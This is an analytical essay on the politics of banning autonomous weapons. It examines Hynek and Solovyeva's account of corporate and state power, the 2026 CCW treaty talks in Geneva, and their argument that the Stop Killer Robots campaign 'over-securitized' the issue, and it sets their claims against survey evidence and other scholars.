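According to Vincent, the 2021 article discusses technology companies in terms of structural and compulsory power. Hynek and Solovyeva acknowledge that people often see these companies as experts, but find the ethical positions of American companies inconsistent or even hypocritical. They also doubt that companies can act outside state control, given the examples of Russia and China.

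Vincent objects that this makes the companies look too weak. The largest American ones can stay profitable without military contracts, so they could stop or at least slow a weapons project by jointly refusing to work on it. Google, for example, decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage, after its employees protested. Vincent also sees structural power in the companies' size and their growing role in defence. She finds some productive power in their reputation for competence, which makes governments and campaigners eager for their support. She thinks only institutional power is largely irrelevant, because companies are not major players in bodies such as the CCW.

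Her point about reputation adds something new. If officials believe that only engineers understand AI, the way engineers describe a system will influence what officials think needs regulating. Her argument about size is weaker. A company can use its wealth against others, which makes wealth a basis for compulsory power in Barnett and Duvall's terms. Structural power would require a relation in which armed forces and software suppliers make each other what they are. Such a relation may be developing, but a company's market value does not demonstrate it.

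Vincent's own evidence also shows that corporate refusal is fragile. Google later accepted part of a large military cloud contract despite its employees' concerns. When one company withdraws from a tender, others usually bid.

In February 2026, Creutz reports, the Pentagon ended its cooperation with Anthropic after the AI company refused to allow the use of its technology for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and the government designated the company a supply chain risk. The dispute partly supports Vincent, because a company did refuse and the government cared enough to retaliate. But the retaliation was also a state's use of compulsory power against a domestic company, so Hynek and Solovyeva's doubts about corporate independence in Russia and China apply to the United States as well.

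Vincent's claim about a united refusal remains untested, because technology companies did not all join Anthropic in refusing. Armed forces now depend heavily on the technology sector, as the American use of language models in the war on Iran suggests, but much less on any one supplier. Companies could therefore have great power over autonomous weapons if they acted together, but competition for contracts gives each of them a reason not to.

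### The treaty talks in November 2026

Guterres's deadline passed without a treaty. The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). By the middle of the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate one within a year.

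The talks overran and collapsed just before five on Saturday morning, according to a Guardian report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). Løvold reports that Russia rejected the word "negotiate" in the final document. The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its content or whether it would be legally binding. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the 128 parties will keep talking until 2028.

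This is consistent with what Hynek and Solovyeva had written, though they had made no dated forecast that it could confirm. Their 2021 article drew attention to blocking coalitions, and Solovyeva and Hynek concluded in 2023 that the effort to establish a legal norm "has not succeeded". In Løvold's headline, the United States shares the blame with Russia, which would make them a coalition. But Russia could have blocked the mandate alone under the consensus rule, so anyone who knew the rule and Russia's position could have predicted the outcome without a theory of four powers.

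### Does the scheme explain outcomes or only sort them?

Before Barnett and Duvall published their classification, the political scientist Stefano Guzzini (1993) warned of a related problem, that scholars overload the concept of power when they keep widening it. He proposed to reserve "power" for what particular agents do and to call effects without a particular agent "governance". Barnett and Duvall reply that governance always involves power, and that Guzzini's narrower concept misses unintended effects. They are right that unintended effects matter, but Guzzini's distinction is still useful here because it separates Russia's veto from the fear of killer robots, which has no identifiable author.

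Sorting a government's policy by the four types of power cannot by itself explain why the government chose it, because opposite policies fit equally well. China's position fits all four types, but so does Russia's outright opposition to a ban. Russia defends its freedom to develop the weapons (compulsory power), insists on the consensus rule (institutional), claims the standing of a great power (structural) and describes autonomous weapons as beneficial (productive).

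The scheme can explain more when one kind of power changes and the others stay roughly the same. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons with 166 votes in favour and Russia, Belarus and North Korea opposed. In the CCW, Russian opposition was enough to prevent negotiations. These different outcomes under different voting rules are strong evidence of institutional power, even though voting for a non-binding resolution commits a state to less than agreeing to negotiate a treaty.

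The consensus rule cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the same convention produced a pre-emptive ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently. A plausible explanation for the difference, based on the theme of military centrality, is that great powers could give up blinding lasers more easily than they can give up autonomy, which is useful in many kinds of weapon. This explanation would fail if armed forces had valued the lasers as highly as autonomy, which researchers could check using budgets and military plans from the time.

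The claim that everything starts with productive power is harder to test. It implies that governments' language should change before their policies do. It would be weakened by evidence that governments usually chose a policy for military reasons and then found the language to defend it. The votes of some European states offer some evidence of this. The Baltic states, Poland and Romania have abstained on autonomous weapons in the General Assembly's disarmament committee, while Austria, France and Germany press for rules. Creutz thinks the abstaining states probably want to keep their options open against Russia. If so, their exposure to a Russian attack explains their votes better than the way they talk about the ethics of machines.

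A government's sense of threat may itself be a product of language and shared history, as a defender of the 2021 article could argue. But if any military motive can count as productive power, no vote could show that something else came first.

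## Why does the book say the campaign against killer robots went too far?

Great-power resistance is the obvious reason there is no treaty banning autonomous weapons. In the fifth chapter of *Militarizing Artificial Intelligence*, Hynek and Solovyeva add that the campaigners hurt their own cause by "over-securitizing" these weapons, which made the case for a ban easier to dismiss. The details of this argument come from the matching 2023 article.

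Non-governmental organisations formed the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in October 2012, modelling it on earlier campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions. One founding member, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, dates from 2009. At its public launch in 2013, the campaign called for a pre-emptive ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons. Solovyeva and Hynek say it has almost 200 member organisations and broad public support.

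### How an issue becomes a matter of security

Securitization theory explains how an issue comes to count as a security issue. It comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of scholars around Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver. In their account, someone with authority makes a "securitizing move" by declaring that something people value, such as a state or the environment, faces a threat to its existence. The move succeeds only if the audience agrees that the threat justifies emergency measures beyond normal politics. For example, a minister who calls migration a threat to the nation has made a securitizing move, but has securitized migration only once the public accepts a measure such as suspending asylum law.

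The Copenhagen School did not try to judge whether a threat is "really" a threat, because that would require an objective measure of security, which in its view no theory has provided.

The Paris School, which includes Didier Bigo and Thierry Balzacq, shifted attention from dramatic speeches to experts and routine work. Border guards, police and intelligence analysts profile populations, calculate risks and create categories, and so decide what counts as a threat. Bigo thought that non-governmental organisations could join in only by "turning professional". Balzacq gave the audience a larger role and studied what persuades it, including emotional intensity, logical rigour and metaphor. Solovyeva and Hynek adopt these writers' emphasis on expertise and metaphor, but they study words and pictures more than routines.

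### Over-securitization

The Copenhagen School also mentioned that actors can securitize too little or too much. They under-securitize when they ignore major causes of a problem for political or pragmatic reasons. Buzan and his colleagues linked over-securitization to traditional scholars, who treated security as an objective matter of states and armies.

Solovyeva and Hynek drop that second meaning and change the first. They define over-securitization as actors manipulating knowledge about a problem so that it appears far more urgent and important than an expert debate would suggest. They add that this need not be intentional. Earlier writers had used the word for cases in which alarm harms the people it should protect, such as refugees, but Solovyeva and Hynek are interested in how alarm harms the cause of those who raise it.

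The new definition needs a standard for judging exaggeration, which the Copenhagen School did without. Solovyeva and Hynek use expert debate as that standard, but many of the experts sided with the campaign. By the time of the article, 4,502 AI and robotics researchers had signed a 2015 open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. Solovyeva and Hynek reply that experts who take up advocacy become biased and damage their scientific credibility. But if signing the letter disqualifies an expert, only those who have not called for a ban can judge whether the campaign exaggerates, and they will almost certainly conclude that it does. A survey of AI and military specialists on both sides would be a fairer test.

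### Hybridization: too many voices

Solovyeva and Hynek say over-securitization happens through two mechanisms. The first is hybridization, in which a campaign's supporters start to spread its message themselves. Scientists, company directors, health workers, UN officials, governments and journalists did this for the campaign against killer robots, as did the general public. In a 2018 poll, 61% of respondents across 26 countries opposed the weapons, and Human Rights Watch, a leading member of the campaign, publicised the figure to support its case.

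As the number of speakers grows, the campaign loses control of its message. A scientist's statement no longer carries more weight than an activist's or a newspaper's, and different versions of the message begin to conflict. Solovyeva and Hynek document three confusions that resulted.

Hynek and Solovyeva found that campaigners disagreed over whether a killer robot has to be able to kill. Human Rights Watch wrote of weapons that select and engage "targets", which would include a drone that attacks only radars, while Amnesty International wrote specifically of human targets.

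Campaigners also disagreed on whether the weapons existed yet. PAX said they did not, while the website Stop Autonomous Weapons said they were "already here". It was therefore unclear whether the campaign wanted to prevent the weapons from being built or abolish existing ones.

The role of AI was uncertain too. The BBC reported a call to ban weapons "controlled by artificial intelligence", but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) noted that autonomous weapons do not necessarily use AI. Ecuador objected to the "militarization" of AI in general, which would also cover surveillance and other support functions.

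Governments that opposed a treaty raised similar points. Russia told the treaty talks in 2017 that the main problem was the lack of working samples of such weapons. China said in 2018 that the weapons still had no clear and agreed definition.

The contradictions are real, but the campaign did not cause all of them. Experts could not establish what the Kargu-2 drones had done in Libya, so even a perfectly disciplined campaign could not have said for certain whether autonomous weapons had been used. The third confusion arises partly from Solovyeva and Hynek's own definition, which, unlike the usual one, requires a weapon to learn. In the passages they quote, Russia and China do not mention the campaigners' inconsistency. A government that wants to delay can ask for a better definition however clear the campaign is.

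The number of voices cannot be the whole problem either, because the successful campaign against landmines had more than a thousand member organisations. Solovyeva and Hynek answer that many voices harm a campaign only when the weapon is complex and people already know it from science fiction. That is plausible, but it means the weapon's complexity explains much of what they attribute to hybridization.

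### Grafting: borrowed fears and the Terminator

The second mechanism, grafting, means attaching a new concern to something people already fear or forbid. The political scientist Richard Price used the term to describe how campaigners had linked landmines to the taboo on chemical weapons. Grafting helped in that case, but Solovyeva and Hynek argue that with autonomous weapons it made people more afraid but less clear about what the threat was.

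Hynek and Solovyeva give several examples of the campaign going too far. Human Rights Watch compared autonomous weapons to blinding lasers, which states banned in 1995, but those lasers had one well-defined effect, permanent blindness. The film *Slaughterbots* showed swarms of small killer drones as weapons of mass destruction. Other supporters drew on the fear that AI will turn against humanity, or on evidence of racial and gender bias in AI. Hynek and Solovyeva object that such bias comes from human decisions rather than from AI as such. This reply is weak because a weapon that misidentifies people of one ethnic group endangers them equally wherever the error came from.

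The most vivid example is *The Terminator*, in which an AI called Skynet becomes self-aware and sends robots to kill people. Solovyeva and Hynek call drawing on such films "diagonal grafting" because it attaches weapons law to popular culture rather than to other law. News outlets illustrated reports on the campaign with humanoid robots from these films.

The campaigners resisted comparisons with the Terminator. Their 2013 launch statement quoted the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who said that killer robots were not self-willed machines like the one in the films. The computer scientist Stuart Russell asked journalists to stop using the Terminator picture, but said he "failed miserably". Solovyeva and Hynek acknowledge all this. They suggest that the campaign simplified the issue and the media simplified it further, but they leave the study of that process to later research. The campaign did choose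 the name "killer robots", so it bears some responsibility for the pictures that followed.

Christopher Ford, then an American assistant secretary of state, made use of the connection. In New Paradigms Forum's *AI, Human-Machine Interaction, and Autonomous Weapons*, he complained of endless Terminator tropes and blamed the activists' messaging. He asked who would not oppose such killer robots, then denied that the world was on a slippery slope to Skynet.

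But the United States had made a more serious case two years earlier, in a paper for the treaty talks, arguing that automated targeting could strike military objectives more accurately and spare civilians. In reply to the legal comparison, Russia accepted that states had banned weapons preventively before, but said that this did not justify banning a much wider class that people understood only roughly. The Terminator was an easy target for Ford, but neither argument depends on the film.

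### The evidence and the advice

Solovyeva and Hynek used discourse analysis. They broke texts into separate statements, looked for repeated ones to see who shared the campaign's language, and then looked for contradictions. They also treated pictures as arguments. They chose texts they considered representative and say the collection is not exhaustive.

This evidence shows that campaigners contradicted one another, but not how often or whether the contradictions changed any government's position. Showing that they did would require evidence such as interviews with diplomats or internal records. A count of contradictions in the landmine campaign would also be a useful comparison, since that campaign succeeded.

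Solovyeva and Hynek say they do not oppose a ban or question the campaign's ethical goals. They also concede that the campaign would have lost its sense of urgency if it had given a balanced account of the technology. They tentatively suggest an expert debate within institutions and a "less ambitious, lowest common denominator strategy", meaning an agreement limited to what nearly everyone can accept.

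Others have since made related proposals. Chang, in *Taming the Terminator*, sees geopolitics as an obstacle to comprehensive rules and favours incremental steps, including targeted prohibitions. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) invites more AI researchers to join the policy debate. Solovyeva and Hynek would presumably welcome the expertise, but their account of hybridization implies that researchers lose authority when they take sides.

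States have already tried much of the advice. The government experts in Geneva work by consensus, which pushes every text towards the minimum that all states will accept, yet they still have not agreed on a treaty.

### Did the message cost the campaign a treaty?

Military interest is a simpler explanation. Wareham (2018), then the campaign's coordinator, named the United States, China, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United Kingdom as continuing to invest in such weapons. States that expect an advantage from a weapon have reason to resist a ban, however carefully campaigners describe it.

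Yet great powers could not stop the landmine treaty. China, India and Russia stayed out of the negotiations, which took place outside the United Nations and allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority, and supporters signed the treaty after 14 months. Great-power opposition is therefore decisive only while talks stay in a forum that requires consensus. The campaign's message could still matter to the middle-sized states that would have to lead talks on killer robots elsewhere. Those states' responses would be the best place to look for the effects of over-securitization, but Solovyeva and Hynek's main examples of dismissive replies come from Russia, China and the United States.

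There is no sign in the number of supporters that the message drove states away. About 30 states backed a ban in 2020, and 98 backed a binding instrument by November 2026. A binding instrument can be milder than a ban, so part of the increase may be due to a softer demand.

In 2013, the political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed 1,000 Americans and reported the results on the blog Duck of Minerva. She asked half of them about "autonomous weapons" and the other half about "killer robots", and the difference in their answers was within the margin of error. Most respondents opposed the weapons under either name, and nearly 40% opposed them strongly. Carpenter concluded that campaigners were channelling an existing fear rather than creating one.

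Carpenter and Kevin Young later tested the influence of films, as they explain in Good Authority. They surveyed 1,000 Americans, asking half about science fiction before the questions on autonomous weapons and the other half afterwards. The order made no significant difference overall. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they had just answered questions about it, but they were a small group.

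These results count against the idea that the words "killer robots" frightened the public into opposing the weapons. They do not refute Solovyeva and Hynek, whose claim is also about governments. The label can give an official like Ford something to ridicule even if it doesn't change voters' minds. Carpenter's findings also do not settle whether years of alarming headlines affect opinion in a way that changing the wording of a questionnaire once does not.

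Rosert and Sauer (2020), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, had already reached a similar conclusion by comparing the campaign with those against landmines and blinding lasers. Frank Sauer belongs to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, so this criticism came partly from inside the campaign. The earlier campaigns had simple messages, that mines maim civilians and that blinding is cruel. Autonomous weapons have no characteristic injury or typical appearance, because autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon. Rosert and Sauer call the term "killer robots" a "double-edged sword" because it attracts attention but makes the problem seem futuristic.

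Solovyeva and Hynek want a calmer debate, but Rosert and Sauer want campaigners to change their moral argument. Rosert and Sauer advise them to rely less on the claim that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers, because better technology may make it untrue. They would stress instead that letting a machine decide to kill violates human dignity, partly because they expect the public to react viscerally to this argument. They also recommend a legal duty to keep weapons under human control and a move to majority voting within the existing talks.

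The history of blinding lasers gives some support to the less emotive approach. Solovyeva and Hynek count that ban as a success for strong stigmatization. According to Rosert and Sauer, however, the ICRC held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991 and persuaded officials with medical, technical and legal evidence, without mobilising the public or openly shaming governments. The United States went from opposing the ban to leading support for it. This version of events supports Solovyeva and Hynek's advice better than their own does, although armed forces may simply have found the lasers easier to give up.

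Rosert and Sauer say their comparison cannot rank the importance of the different factors, and they also point to the lack of a "champion state" to lead the effort, as Canada did for landmines. Their agreement with Solovyeva and Hynek makes it more likely that the message was a poor fit for the weapon, but it does not show that a better message would have produced a treaty.

### The campaign's own case

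Stop Killer Robots argues that machines lack the compassion needed for complex ethical choices and that their use would spread from war to policing and border control. Its central argument never depended on self-aware robots. In the campaign's view, the alarm is justified because a technology is easier to stop before armed forces depend on it.

The campaign has also changed its message. It has increasingly dropped the word "fully" from "fully autonomous weapons", and by 2021 it defined autonomous weapons as those in which, after activation, sensor processing rather than an immediate human command determines what the weapon attacks, and when and where. Stop Killer Robots (2021) also called for a ban on all systems that use sensors to target people, as one part of a treaty to preserve meaningful human control. It described automated killing as the extreme case of "digital dehumanisation", or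 treating people as data.

This version avoids two of the three confusions, because it does not require a weapon to contain AI and would apply to existing weapons as well as future ones. It also follows the direction Rosert and Sauer recommended, since even a more accurate weapon would reduce its victim to data. Solovyeva and Hynek acknowledge that the definition has become more sophisticated but write that they see no substantial change in the campaign's message. They could fairly object that the campaign has added still more issues to its original one by including policing, borders and bias.

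Recent events have also strengthened the campaign's case. Tech Policy Press' *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* argues that the wars in Ukraine and Gaza have confirmed many of the fears of Joseph Weizenbaum, an early computer scientist and critic of AI. Alarm that seemed excessive compared with the expert debate of 2022 seems less so now that armies use language models in war, so the judgement that a campaign has over-securitized a weapon depends partly on when it is made.

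### In what sense is this critical security studies?

*Critical Security Studies* (Peoples and Vaughan-Williams, 2010) distinguishes two meanings of "critical" in security studies. Critical Theory, with capital letters, aims at emancipation, which here means freeing people, especially the weak and the poor, from what oppresses them. In lowercase, "critical theory" is a looser term that includes many approaches and goals.

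Before Hynek wrote about autonomous weapons, he and Chandler argued in *No emancipatory alternative, no critical security studies* (2013) that the field should drop the word "critical" from its name. Its founders in the 1990s had wanted to put individuals before states, but they relied on Western governments and international institutions to do this, and many became policy advisers. The Copenhagen School then gave up the goal of emancipation and instead described how securitization works. Later critics, including the Paris School, distrusted emancipation altogether. Hynek and Chandler concluded that scholars should study security without pretending that study "is somehow the same as critique".

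By that standard, the 2023 article is not critical security studies in the emancipatory sense. It is critical only in the looser sense that it examines how people construct a threat. Its advice on how to reach an agreement is also close to what the theorist Robert Cox called "problem-solving" theory, which works within the world as it is. Solovyeva and Hynek recommend calm expert talks, which fits the Copenhagen School's general preference for moving issues out of emergency politics.

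Solovyeva and Hynek cite Hynek and Chandler's 2013 article when they describe the "birth of 'scientific policy advocacy'" among scientists who support the campaign. Hynek and Chandler had written of "'critical' policy advocacy", complaining that scholars had lent radical language to powerful Western states. In 2023, Solovyeva and Hynek complain instead that scientists have lent their authority to a movement that opposes what the strongest military powers want. The risk of bias may be the same, but a coalition of activists, scientists and smaller states that challenges the great powers looks rather like the "counter-hegemonic" struggle that Hynek and Chandler had found missing from the field.
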